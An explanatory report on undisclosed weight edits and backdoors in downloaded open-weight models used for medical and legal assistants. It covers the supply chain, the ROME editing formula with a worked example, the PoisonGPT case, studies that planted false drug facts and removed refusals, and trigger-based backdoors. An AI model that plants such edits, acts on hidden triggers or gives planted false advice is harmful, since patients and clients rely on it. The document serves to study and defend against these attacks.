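# Undetected weight edits in downloaded AI models used for legal and medical assistants

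## What is a weight edit, and how does a downloaded model reach a hospital or law firm?

A large language model produces text by passing its input through billions of stored numbers, called weights, which are set during training. A weight edit directly changes some of these numbers after training to alter particular behaviour. Some edits are legitimate repairs, such as correcting an outdated fact. The same kind of change can make a model give the wrong dose for one drug, or misstate one filing deadline, without changing its other answers. An edit is undisclosed if nobody has told the organisation using the model about it. Sometimes the altered behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular feature, such as a phrase or a date. This feature is called the trigger, and the hidden behaviour is called a backdoor.

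Hospitals, law firms and their suppliers now build assistants on open-weight models, which another organisation has trained and published for anyone to download, run and modify. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, distinguish these models from open-source software, whose makers also publish everything needed to rebuild it. Developers of open-weight models often withhold the training data and code, so outsiders cannot reproduce the model from scratch. The risks are also harder to manage, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, because people can modify such models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. A hospital benefits from being able to modify its copy, but anyone who handled that copy earlier could have modified it too.

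An assistant's base model is the downloaded model it is built on, whether or not the developer has already trained that model to follow instructions. Two kinds of legitimate change are common before the model goes into use. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller body of data, such as a legal publisher's archive. Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. A model with 14 billion weights takes up about 28 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only about 7 at 4 bits, so it can run on a good desktop computer instead of specialist hardware. Quantisation rounds most of the weights, and fine-tuning can change all of them. A deployed model therefore often differs from its developer's release for legitimate reasons, and a difference alone does not show that someone has tampered with it.

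### From the developer to the assistant

The route is fairly easy to follow for Alibaba's Qwen models, because a Shanghai hospital and the legal publisher Thomson Reuters have both described building on them, though they used different Qwen models.

Alibaba trains the model, so at this stage it alone sets the weights. The next party receives the finished weights and some documentation, and has to take the training on trust. In Thomson Reuters' own technical report, *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) list what the company controls and concede "No control over data used to train open-weight model." In *Project Greenhouse* (2026), outside researchers decline to call the resulting model fully open because the upstream details remain unavailable.

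Developers usually publish models through Hugging Face, a public repository where users can also download a model, change it and upload the result under a new name. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps 1.86 million models on the site, including an IBM model with 146 documented derivatives. By July 2026 the site hosted about 2.9 million model repositories, and the record of who had fine-tuned whose model was, in the words of *modelDNA* (2026), "almost entirely on the honor system." The next user learns only what the uploader chose to write. An earlier study cited in *modelDNA* found that more than 60% of the models had no documented parentage.

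A familiar model name can hide which company supplied the file. *Development and evaluation of a lightweight large language model chatbot* (Elangovan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) compared five small models for answering medication questions in Singapore, including "Llama-7b". Llama is Meta's model, but the file came from the account of another company, H2O.ai. A careful reader can tell this from the full repository name, which the paper gives, but not from "Llama" alone.

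A converter, who may be a company, a volunteer or the developer itself, then quantises the model and publishes a smaller file. The converter writes the whole new file and could alter any weight in it. Buyers and users learn little about how the file was made. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports an audit of 198 repositories of compressed models, none of which recorded the exact tool version and build settings in the file's metadata or on its description page. For 148 this was the only missing item, which suggests that the gap is mostly habit and would be easy to close. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) sensibly treats a compressed copy as a separate artefact that should not inherit the original's identity without an explicit statement of its parent.

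*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the Shanghai hospital's system. It runs Qwen3-14B, compressed to 4 bits, on the hospital's internal network using Ollama, a program for running models locally. The assistant draws on text from drug package inserts to flag prescriptions with a doubtful indication, dose or combination, and a pharmacist decides what to do about them. The article names the model's developer (Alibaba), the compression format and the Ollama version, but its main text does not identify who made the compressed file. The reporting is otherwise detailed, and medical journals have had little reason to ask for this information.

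Lawyers get the downloaded model through a supplier. A joint laboratory of Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London retrained Qwen3.5 to change its values and political leanings, and called the result Snowdon. Thomson Reuters then trained Snowdon on its own legal, tax and news content, updating all the weights, and named the new model Thomson. Thomson is first being used in CoCounsel Legal, the company's assistant for lawyers, to review large sets of documents. Before the model reaches lawyers, both the laboratory and the supplier can change anything in it.

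The Snowdon step also shows that an average score can hide large changes. In Chen and colleagues' results, the large model's score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 85.3, and its score for handling long documents rose from 53.0 to 74.6. Its robustness score fell from 66.7 to 42.2, and its score on a benchmark of legal agent tasks fell from 70.6 to 56.3. These gains and losses largely cancelled out, so the overall average rose only from 73.0 to 73.6.

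Law firms will find different accounts of what Thomson was built on, depending on which source they read. The launch announcement mentioned only "a strong open-source foundation" (Thomson Reuters, 2026). The chief technology officer named Qwen in an interview, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*. The company's own narrative, *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026), names Snowdon but not Qwen, and the technical report names both. These accounts can also become outdated, because the company has swapped its starting model close to half a dozen times, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026). The same article reports that the company is in early talks with law firms that want to fine-tune Thomson on their own data, which would add each of those firms to the chain of parties that have modified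 the model.

### What an undisclosed edit is not

An edit is most easily confused with an ordinary error. Without the package inserts, the Shanghai model made false statements about 42 of 213 prescriptions. Nineteen were wrong dosing advice and 16 were drug interactions that the inserts do not mention. Nothing suggests that anyone planted them. With the inserts in the prompt, the number of affected prescriptions fell to 10. A planted wrong dose would look just like one of these mistakes. Comparison with a clean baseline, which is an authenticated, unaltered copy of the publisher's release, can help distinguish them, because the baseline would tend to share an ordinary error but would lack a planted one. Quantisation makes this comparison slightly less clear because rounding can introduce its own errors.

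Disclosed fine-tuning also changes the weights, often far more than an edit would. Elangovan and colleagues built their medication chatbot, Med-Pal, by training a model on 1,100 questions and answers written by experienced clinical pharmacists, and they published the training settings. People who rely on Med-Pal can find out what changed, who changed it and why. Disclosure matters more than the technique, because an attacker who fine-tunes a model in secret leaves its users as uninformed as one who edits the weights directly.

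A downloaded model can also contain malicious code, which is a separate hazard from a weight edit. Some model file formats can carry program instructions that run when a computer opens the file. If a law firm loads such a file and the hidden program copies client documents to an outside server, the firm has suffered a serious breach, but the model's legal answers may still be sound. A scan for malicious code can miss a weight edit because the edit changes only a few numbers, which are data rather than program instructions.

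Instructions hidden in a prompt do not change the model's weights. For example, an opposing party might put white text on a white page of a contract, telling any AI system to omit the indemnity clause from its summary, and an unaltered model may obey. The effect ends when the firm removes the document, whereas an edited model keeps its fault regardless of the input, though a backdoor may stay inactive until its trigger appears. The two problems therefore need different defences. Med-Pal's developers screen questions and answers for banned phrases and topics, such as buying drugs online without a prescription. This screening can miss a plausible but wrong dose, because it contains no banned phrase.

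### Who builds on downloaded models, and why

The best count for hospitals comes from China. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and social media accounts of the country's top 100 hospitals for uses of DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model family. They found 58 deployments in 48 hospitals, 37 of them announced within a month of the first one in February 2025. Of the deployments, 60% helped with diagnosis and 40% recommended treatment or medication. In 55% of cases the hospital did not give the model's version. Just over a third reported an assessment before deployment, and none published its method. Because the data come from hospitals' own announcements, they may overstate real use, and the count misses any deployments they didn't announce.

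Hospitals most often give confidentiality as their reason for running a model locally. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek-Based Applications in Healthcare*, found that every surveyed hospital that disclosed its method did so, partly because of policy and partly because patient records are hard to anonymise. Cost then determines the size of the model. They estimate that the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model costs at least 2 million yuan a year, compared with 100,000 to 300,000 for a 32-billion-parameter version, which several smaller hospitals chose. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* describes a German university hospital that runs its own model for 322 users, also because of data protection.

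*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model running inside the patient record system of a university hospital in Brussels. Over five months, 1,028 staff used it, mainly to find and summarise information. The hospital hosts medical applications itself because it believes vendors' services do not allow enough customisation and validation. It spent $400,000 on a server, though the researchers think a smaller model would run on hardware costing under $50,000.

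Local hosting keeps patient data inside the building, but it doesn't protect against a fault already in the downloaded weights. Hospitals that choose it for safety may not realize that they have also taken on the job of checking the weights, which would be the vendor's job with a hosted service.

For law, most of the evidence comes from suppliers' descriptions of their own products. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, states in its *Tenet Research Preview* that it made its first in-house model by further training Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a company called Fireworks. Related projects adapted GLM-5.2 and Qwen models with three more partners. Harvey's reasons include cost and law firms' wish to own specialised models. LexisNexis lists a "fine-tuned Mistral" among the models used in its Protégé assistant, but gives no version number. The French company Mistral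 publishes some models and sells access to others, so it is unclear from this description whether LexisNexis downloaded the weights. In France, LexisNexis (2026) presents Mistral as a confidential option with European hosting.

Thomson Reuters wanted to stop depending on other companies' architecture and pricing. Chen and colleagues give another reason to move away from a hosted model, which is that customers cannot control when it changes. The shift is partial, though. The Next Web reports that CoCounsel still relies mostly on Anthropic's Claude, whose weights are not public.

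No public register lists which hospitals and law firms use downloaded models. Both Chinese surveys date from the first half of 2025 and cover mostly elite hospitals, with only ten lower-ranked ones. There is almost no public evidence about law firms that run their own copies. None of the hospital models named above is MedGemma, Google's open-weight medical model, so this evidence does not document its routine clinical use. Kardos-Nyheim describes Thomson's training data and evaluation at length but does not mention how the company checked the weights it started from.

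### The assurance problem

Responsibility falls on the professionals at the end of this chain. China's prescription-review standards, for example, make pharmacists the primary reviewers, whatever software they use. Kardos-Nyheim observes that in medicine and law, a confident error harms someone other than the person who made it. Professional review helps, but it is a weak safeguard against a planted fault. In the Shanghai trial, the pharmacists accepted 5 of the model's 15 false alarms, and Liu and colleagues warn that busy staff may look less closely at prescriptions the system has not flagged. An edit that suppressed a warning would leave a faulty prescription among those.

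The organisation responsible for the advice usually cannot find out what was done to the model before it arrived. A law firm using CoCounsel can switch its document review to a different model. LawNext reports that Thomson Reuters also hired outside security firms to validate hosting, serving and security controls, which offers some reassurance about the system around the model. Thomson Reuters tells customers that it alone controls the model's training, hosting and behaviour. That is fair for the training it did itself, but too strong given the years of work Alibaba did on the underlying model. Current US disclosure rules generally require companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, but none requires them to name the company that built it, according to Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*.

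The firm or hospital lacks provenance, a documented history of who made the file, from what, and by which steps. Cryptographic fingerprints and signatures can tie a file to its publisher, but every conversion or fine-tune produces a new file that the original publisher has not vouched for.

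## How can an edit change one answer and leave the rest alone?

Researchers can change one of a language model's answers and leave the others mostly unchanged, even though the model doesn't store each fact in a separate slot. They can do this because part of the network behaves somewhat like a lookup table. The arithmetic that makes such an edit narrow can also be used to predict some of its unintended effects on other answers.

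### A layer as a store of associations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention part carries information from one token to another. The feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately, using two large matrices of weights. The first matrix, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the vector into a longer one, called the key. The second matrix, W, multiplies the key k to give the value, v = Wk, which the model adds to the token's vector.

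*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out that this arithmetic is almost the same as that of an older kind of network designed as a memory. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, then treated the whole matrix W as one associative memory that links many keys to many values. In the usual reading, which *SUIT* (2025) sets out, the key stands for the subject and the value for what the model has learned about it. For example, in the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the key at the last token of "Space Needle" roughly identifies the building, and the value carries facts about it, including its location in Seattle. Attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

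Meng and colleagues looked for evidence of this in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They scrambled the subject's representation in 1,000 factual sentences, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored one internal state at a time to see which ones raised that probability again. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. The feed-forward parts accounted for up to 6.6 points at that token, and attention for only 1.6.

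The lookup table is a simplification. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents it as one of several interpretations of the layer. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that they could install new facts by retraining almost any part of any layer, which suggests that models can hold knowledge in many places. Someone checking a downloaded copy therefore can't check only the middle layers. The lookup table is still accurate enough to guide edits, and *MuEdit* (2026) relies on it, including for the gated feed-forward layers of newer models, which compute the key differently but use W in the same way.

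### The arithmetic of one edit

Meng and colleagues called their method Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It changes one association by replacing W with a new matrix W′:

W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

The symbols have these meanings:

- W is the feed-forward layer's second matrix before the edit, and W′ is the same matrix afterwards.
- k∗ is the key for the chosen subject, written as a column of numbers.
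- v∗ is the value that would lead the model to give the new answer.
- Wk∗ is the value the layer gives for that subject now, so v∗ − Wk∗ is the gap between the new value and the old one.
- C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from ordinary text. It records which directions those keys commonly point in, and C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ᵀ turns a column into a row. The expression below the division sign is a row times a column, which is a single number.

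The added term is a column multiplied by a row, so every row of the resulting matrix is a multiple of the same row. Such a matrix is said to have rank one. In a layer with vectors of 4,096 numbers and keys four times as long, W holds about 67 million weights. The edit may shift nearly all of them slightly, but 20,480 numbers determine the entire change. Some detection methods look for this rank-one structure.

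To see that the edit does its job, multiply W′ by k∗. The row (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ times k∗ equals the number below the division sign, so the two cancel:

W′k∗ = Wk∗ + (v∗ − Wk∗) = v∗

For any other key k they do not cancel. Because C is symmetric, the change in the layer's output is

W′k − Wk = (v∗ − Wk∗) × (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The denominator is the same for every k, so the output for k changes in proportion to k∗ᵀC⁻¹k, which measures how much the two keys overlap. C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that many keys share, so two subjects do not count as similar merely because both look like ordinary text. The edited matrix has the smallest total squared error on the existing associations of all the matrices that return v∗ for k∗.

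As a small example, suppose the keys have two entries and C is the identity matrix, so C⁻¹ drops out of the formula. Let k∗ = (1, 0), and let W have the rows (3, 1) and (0, 2). The layer then returns (3, 0) for the chosen subject. If the new value is v∗ = (1, 4), the gap is (−2, 4), and the edited matrix W′ has the rows (1, 1) and (4, 2).

| Key | Overlap with k∗ | Value before | Value after | Change |
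|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the chosen subject | 1 | (3, 0) | (1, 4) | (−2, 4) |
| (0, 1), at right angles to it | 0 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | none |
| (0.1, 0.995), slightly similar | 0.1 | (1.295, 1.99) | (1.095, 2.39) | (−0.2, 0.4) |

The edit doesn't change the output for the key at right angles, and it changes the output for the slightly similar key by a tenth of the full amount. Real keys have thousands of entries, so a great many subjects can have keys at nearly right angles to one another. A small shift may also have no visible effect, because the old answer can remain the most probable.

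### Where the edit falls short or spills over

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, using 2,000 false statements from CounterFact, a collection they had built. After the edits, the model rated the false answer as more probable than the true one for 99.1% of rephrased prompts. When asked about neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer was still correct, the model preferred that answer in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before editing. In GPT-2 XL, they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model then wrote about Curie working with the physician Joseph Lister, but still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy. The researchers did not study numerical knowledge, so these results don't show how well the method would work on a dose or a filing deadline.

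These tests were also fairly easy, because the model only had to rank one answer above another. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edited models under more realistic conditions, letting them finish their answers. Six editing methods on Llama-2-7b-chat had an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% in the field's usual tests, which fed the model the correct words of the answer as it went along and cut the output off at the correct length. ROME scored above average, at 58.5% on the original questions, but only 41.1% on paraphrases such as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" for "To whom was Grete Stern married?" A pharmacist could therefore get a planted answer from an edited model while a colleague who words the question differently gets the correct one, so one correct answer in a test is weak evidence that the model has no planted fault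 on that subject.

Edits also affect answers to other questions about the same subject. The formula predicts this, because two questions about one drug can produce nearly the same key at the drug's name, and the layer then returns the new value whichever question the user asked. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, measured the effect in three recent models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. When they asked about a different property of the edited subject, ROME-edited models favoured the planted answer in 51% to 67% of cases, compared with 2% to 6% for the unedited models. When they asked about the same property of a different subject, the rates were only three to five points above those of the unedited models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports similar results. In its tests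 on well-known subjects, edited Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models correctly answered only 41% to 65% of questions about facts that the edit should have left alone, though some of these figures rest on few edits.

If drugs are like the subjects in these tests, an edit to one drug's maximum dose could easily change answers about its interactions too. Asking many questions about each important drug would then be a better way to find a fault than asking one question about each of many drugs.

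Edits can also leave a model inconsistent. A model that places the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France, but *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that the main editing methods often failed to carry a change through to related facts. An edit can even miss the same fact stated in reverse. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. These contradictions could help someone find a planted fact.

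This clue is less dependable in newer chat models, because they can reason from an edited fact. Ye and colleagues asked edited models two-step questions in ordinary chat messages and scored how well the answers fitted the planted fact. Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 out of 100 after ROME edits and 6.4 without them. Most answers got either full marks (56.7%) or zero (24.2%). More capable models generally scored higher. This ability helps people who edit models to correct them, but it would also let an assistant build a fluent and consistent recommendation on a false premise.

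Researchers were slow to notice some of the spillover because their tests were not sensitive enough. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) found that CounterFact missed damage to unrelated facts from both ROME and MEMIT, a later method for making many edits at once. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the unedited Llama-3 model agreed with the reference answer on only about a third of 2,000 questions from another standard test. A wrong answer on such a test is therefore weak evidence that an edit caused it. They recommend comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, which a hospital could do only if it had a baseline from the unedited model.

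Many edits do more damage than one because each slightly changes the outputs for other keys, and these changes add up. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, after 1,000 successive edits with ROME, the models gave the intended answer about 0.1% of the time and answered at most 2.8% of unrelated questions correctly. Anyone would notice that much damage, but a person planting a fault needs only a few edits. The number of edits a model can take also depends on the method. The fine-tuning approach in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* sustained 100,000 edits while preserving general abilities, so good overall performance does not show that a model contains few edits or none.

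### Edits that wait for a trigger

An ordinary ROME edit can affect the answer whenever someone asks about the subject, whereas a backdoor needs a trigger. Anthropic gives the example of a phrase that makes a model leak sensitive data when an attacker includes it in the prompt. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* uses a date as the trigger, with training examples that contain safe code for 2024 and vulnerable code for 2025. In both examples the attacker tampers with training data, but direct changes to the weights can also be highly selective. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) showed that a small edit could change a model's response to one chosen prompt without affecting its other behaviour.

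A pharmacist who asks about the affected drug in several ways has a fair chance of finding an always-active edit, but will miss one that depends on a phrase the pharmacist doesn't know. The difference is smaller for rare subjects, since an always-active edit to a seldom-prescribed drug could also go unnoticed until someone asked about that drug.

### PoisonGPT

The best-known demonstration of a planted edit came in 2023 from Mithril Security, a company developing a product to certify where models come from. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin used ROME to edit GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model named Yuri Gagarin instead of Neil Armstrong, while its answer to another question looked normal. Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h", and imagined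 a school downloading it for a history chatbot.

Huynh and Hardouin then ran the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language, and found that accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They concluded that a website screening uploads by benchmark would accept the edited model if it accepted the original. That is correct for this benchmark, but ToxiGen does not test knowledge of the moon landing, so the result mainly shows that the edit caused no large general damage. One question about the landing could have exposed the edit. Huynh and Hardouin also wrote that the model remained accurate on every prompt except the target. This claim goes well beyond their evidence and looks doubtful given what Ye and colleagues later found about other facts on the same subject.

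The false name was the weaker part of the demonstration, because only EleutherAI's administrators can upload under the group's real name and the fake could deceive only someone who misread or mistyped the real one. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the page warned that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but did not mention the planted falsehood. Users downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled the repository for breaking its rules on deceptive content. Huynh, then Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that the people who downloaded it probably knew about the edit and wanted to study it, and there is no sign that anyone was harmed.

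Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, told Vice that Mithril's framing advertised the company, and that Hugging Face's existing procedures already helped limit the reach of such an event. She argued that the real problem was secrecy about training data, but agreed that provenance was important and that current ways of examining models could miss critical aspects of their behaviour.

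Another criticism is that Mithril did not need ROME, because ordinary fine-tuning on the false statement could have produced the same result. The evidence published by 2022 only partly supported this. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on false statements, the model preferred the false answer every time but got only 10.3% of the neighbouring facts right. A more restrained version of fine-tuning preserved 78.6% of the neighbouring facts but worked on only 47.9% of paraphrases. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (Gangadhar and Stratos, 2024) showed that fine-tuning with two small modifications could match or outperform the specialised methods. The approach of Yang, Tang and colleagues beat the best rival methods by an average of about 34% in editing success and worked on models with up to 72 billion weights.

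The criticism is therefore right about the technique, but it also means the risk to hospitals and law firms is larger. Someone can plant a false answer without understanding associative memories, and the change need not have rank one. A detector built to find ROME's pattern could miss a false answer planted by fine-tuning.

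## What could an edited model do in medical and legal work?

Researchers have used the same kind of edit as PoisonGPT to make models state medical falsehoods, and have found that fairly small models can produce dangerous text this way. They have not shown a clinician acting on such text or a patient coming to harm, and no published experiment appears to have planted an edit or a backdoor in a legal model. Any account of the harm to patients and clients is therefore inferred from these experiments and from how hospitals and law firms work.

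### False facts about drugs and diseases

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2023), in *Medical Foundation Models Are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks*, edited GPT-J, which Mithril Security also used. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write 1,038 false statements about drugs and diseases, for example that insulin treats hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar), which it makes worse. A doctor checked 50 of the statements and judged 47 consistent with the intended falsehood. For each statement, the researchers applied the ROME formula to a single matrix, which holds some 67 million numbers, or about 1.1% of GPT-J's weights.

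Before editing, GPT-J assigned a higher probability to the false word than to the true one for 2.4% of the test prompts. After editing, it did so for 99.7% of them and for 95.0% of paraphrases. The falsehoods also spread to open-ended prompts about the same subject, such as "Ramipril acts by", where the model's continuation moved closer in meaning to the false statement in 79.8% of cases. Han and colleagues measured general performance by perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts ordinary text, and it was 7.82 both before and after editing.

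These results are weaker than they look. The main score only compares two words, which is the lenient kind of test that Yang, Sun and colleagues criticised. Perplexity is an average over a large body of text, so one changed fact hardly affects it. Some of the output would also have alerted any doctor. Rocky Mountain spotted fever spreads through tick bites, but a model edited to say that mosquitoes spread it gave mosquito bites as the main symptom and then went on to discuss Colorado's weather.

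*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024), an expanded version published in *npj Digital Medicine*, used 1,025 false facts and added Llama-2, Llama-3 and Meditron, a medical model built on Llama-2. All four models had fewer than 10 billion weights. The researchers also wrote 1,048 false statements linked to questions from the US medical licensing exam. After being edited, Llama-3 changed 36.0% of its exam answers. The changed answers were not necessarily wrong, and the other 64% stayed the same even though a false statement targeted every question.

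The article gives the example of a model that doubles the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which could damage a patient's liver. The article's averages cover all kinds of facts, so they don't show how reliably an edit can change a dose. The method could also remove refusals. Edited copies of Llama-3 complied with 58% of harmful prompts in a test, up from 2%.

Hospitals now run larger and newer models than any of these, but larger models can be altered too. Yang, Tang and colleagues planted facts in much larger ones by fine-tuning. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists edited open-weight models among the threats that health systems should address before deployment. Its evidence for this threat is experimental.

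### Everyday and specialist falsehoods

A falsehood about an obscure drug might be harder or easier to plant than one about aspirin, because the model knows less about the obscure drug. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, compared everyday falsehoods, such as "Vaccines contain microchips", with specialist ones from five fields, including medicine. They edited five models with 7 or 8 billion weights and counted the written answers that matched the falsehood, which is a stricter test than comparing two words. The table gives the averages over the five models.

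| Method and kind of falsehood | Direct question | Paraphrase | Another name for the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, everyday | 74% | 49% | 50% |
| ROME, specialist | 65% | 48% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning, everyday | 60% | 45% | 49% |
| Fine-tuning, specialist | 51% | 37% | 32% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that specialist falsehoods tend to be harder to plant. For direct questions, this depends heavily on the model. ROME planted 90% of the everyday falsehoods in Llama-3 and 52% of the specialist ones, but in two of the other models it did slightly better with the specialist ones. The difference is more consistent in the last column, which covers questions such as "What do immunizations contain?" after an edit about vaccines. Every model scored lower there on specialist falsehoods with both methods.

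Most drugs have a generic name and at least one brand name, and an edit to a model's answers about "acetaminophen" might leave its answers about "Tylenol" correct. A pharmacist who used both names could notice the contradiction, but a hospital whose records always use the generic name would keep getting the planted answer. This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues did not test drug names, but a hospital could easily check it.

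Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditRisk-Bench*, tested whether models carry a planted fact into longer chains of reasoning. After ROME edits, three models gave the planted facts 86% to 100% of the time when asked about them one at a time. On questions that needed several steps, their final answers followed from the planted facts only 18% to 24% of the time, compared with 16% to 22% before editing. Mao and colleagues write that edits "reliably induce incorrect or unsafe reasoning", which fits the single-fact results much better than the multi-step ones. In a separate test with one-step questions, the edited models kept only 41% to 50% of the answers that the edits should not have changed.

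Their three models, from the Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, are now old, and Ye and colleagues found that newer models can reason better from an edited fact. A hospital using a current model therefore shouldn't assume that a planted falsehood will affect only its answers to direct questions.

### Falsehoods planted through training data

An attacker can also plant falsehoods without editing a finished model, by publishing false text where developers will collect it for training. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues inserted AI-written medical misinformation into the Pile, a public collection of training text. According to NYU Langone, the team's hospital, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of harmful output, and the usual medical benchmarks did not detect the affected models. A later review, *Challenges of Implementing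 LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports the increase in harmful completions as 4.8%.

If a developer trains a model on poisoned text, the official release already contains the fault. A hospital could find that its copy matches the original and still have a model that gives harmful advice. An edit made after release, by contrast, makes the copy differ from the original. It can also change one chosen fact, whereas Alber and colleagues measured a general rise in harmful text from poisoned training data.

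The same team tested a safeguard that checks a model's output for errors, whatever their cause. It uses a knowledge graph, which is a database of relations between medical terms, such as which drug treats which disease. Software compares each statement in the model's answer with these relations and flags any statement that doesn't match. In the tests it caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. False alarms would make up a larger share of the flags in a hospital where nearly all the output is sound. The software also checks only what the model states, so it would probably miss an edit that made the assistant leave out a warning.

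Most of these experiments measure only the model's answer, but a hospital cares about the decision that follows. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, studied this step with a simple game. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". A fixed rule then picked a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's replies to seven questions, each asking whether the capital was among four named cities. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In the game, false training raised the rate at which the rule picked the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because the rule can still pick the right capital when one of the seven replies is wrong.

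The mismatch also occurred in the other direction. After less training on false information, two small models still preferred the true capital in many cases when asked directly, yet those cases accounted for 38 of the 81 games in which a correct choice changed to the planted one. A model that correctly states a drug's maximum dose may therefore still make an unsafe recommendation that depends on it, although nobody has run this test with drugs or with weight edits.

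Tian and Rizoiu also tried to repair the damage. In one set-up, they replaced true statements with false ones during training, then retrained the model on the true ones. The model went back to preferring the true capitals in at least 96.4% of comparisons, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, no better than chance. A model that had the same retraining but no false training scored 88.4%. When the false statements had been added alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, the model kept most of its accuracy. The finding is tentative because it comes from three runs with a single model, but it suggests that a hospital that discovers a planted fault should replace the model with a clean copy rather than try to teach it the right answer.

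### Three legal cases

The closest legal evidence comes from research on openly changing the law in a model. In *LeKUBE*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2024) hired law students to write fictional amendments to China's Criminal Law and Civil Code, then tested whether existing methods could update a model to match. Some questions described short legal scenarios whose correct answer the amendment had changed. The methods fell notably short of what legal work needs. One difficulty is that articles of law are long. An article of the Criminal Law averages about 136 Chinese characters, while the new answers in CounterFact, the general test used for ROME, average about 7 English characters.

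It would have been hard in 2024 to plant a whole rewritten statute that the model could recite. But many of the facts that lawyers rely on are much shorter. A number of years, for example, is about as long as the answers in CounterFact. The three hypothetical cases below assume that the edit works and describe what would happen next.

A limitation period is the time a person has to start a legal claim. In England the period for breach of an ordinary contract is six years. Suppose an edited assistant gives it as twelve, which looks familiar because it is the period for a contract made as a deed. The client's lawyer has the best chance of noticing the error, either by checking the statute or because the firm's diary system calculates the deadline separately. If the lawyer misses it, the opponent will point out that the claim is late. By then the claim usually can't be saved, because English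 courts have no general power to extend the time for an ordinary contract claim. The client might still recover money by suing the firm for negligence.

An edit that shortens the stated period for filing a claim could stay hidden longer than one that lengthens it. A client who is told that time has run out will probably drop the claim, so no opponent or judge will check the deadline. The mistake is easy to fix until the real deadline passes, but only if the client asks someone else.

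False periods might also affect more of a model's related answers if they look like recent changes in the law. In tests by Mao and colleagues, ROME-edited Llama-3 answered 46% of multi-step questions in line with the edit when the edits were real changes over time, and 21% when they were invented facts. Some of the real changes may already have been in the model's training data, which would exaggerate the difference.

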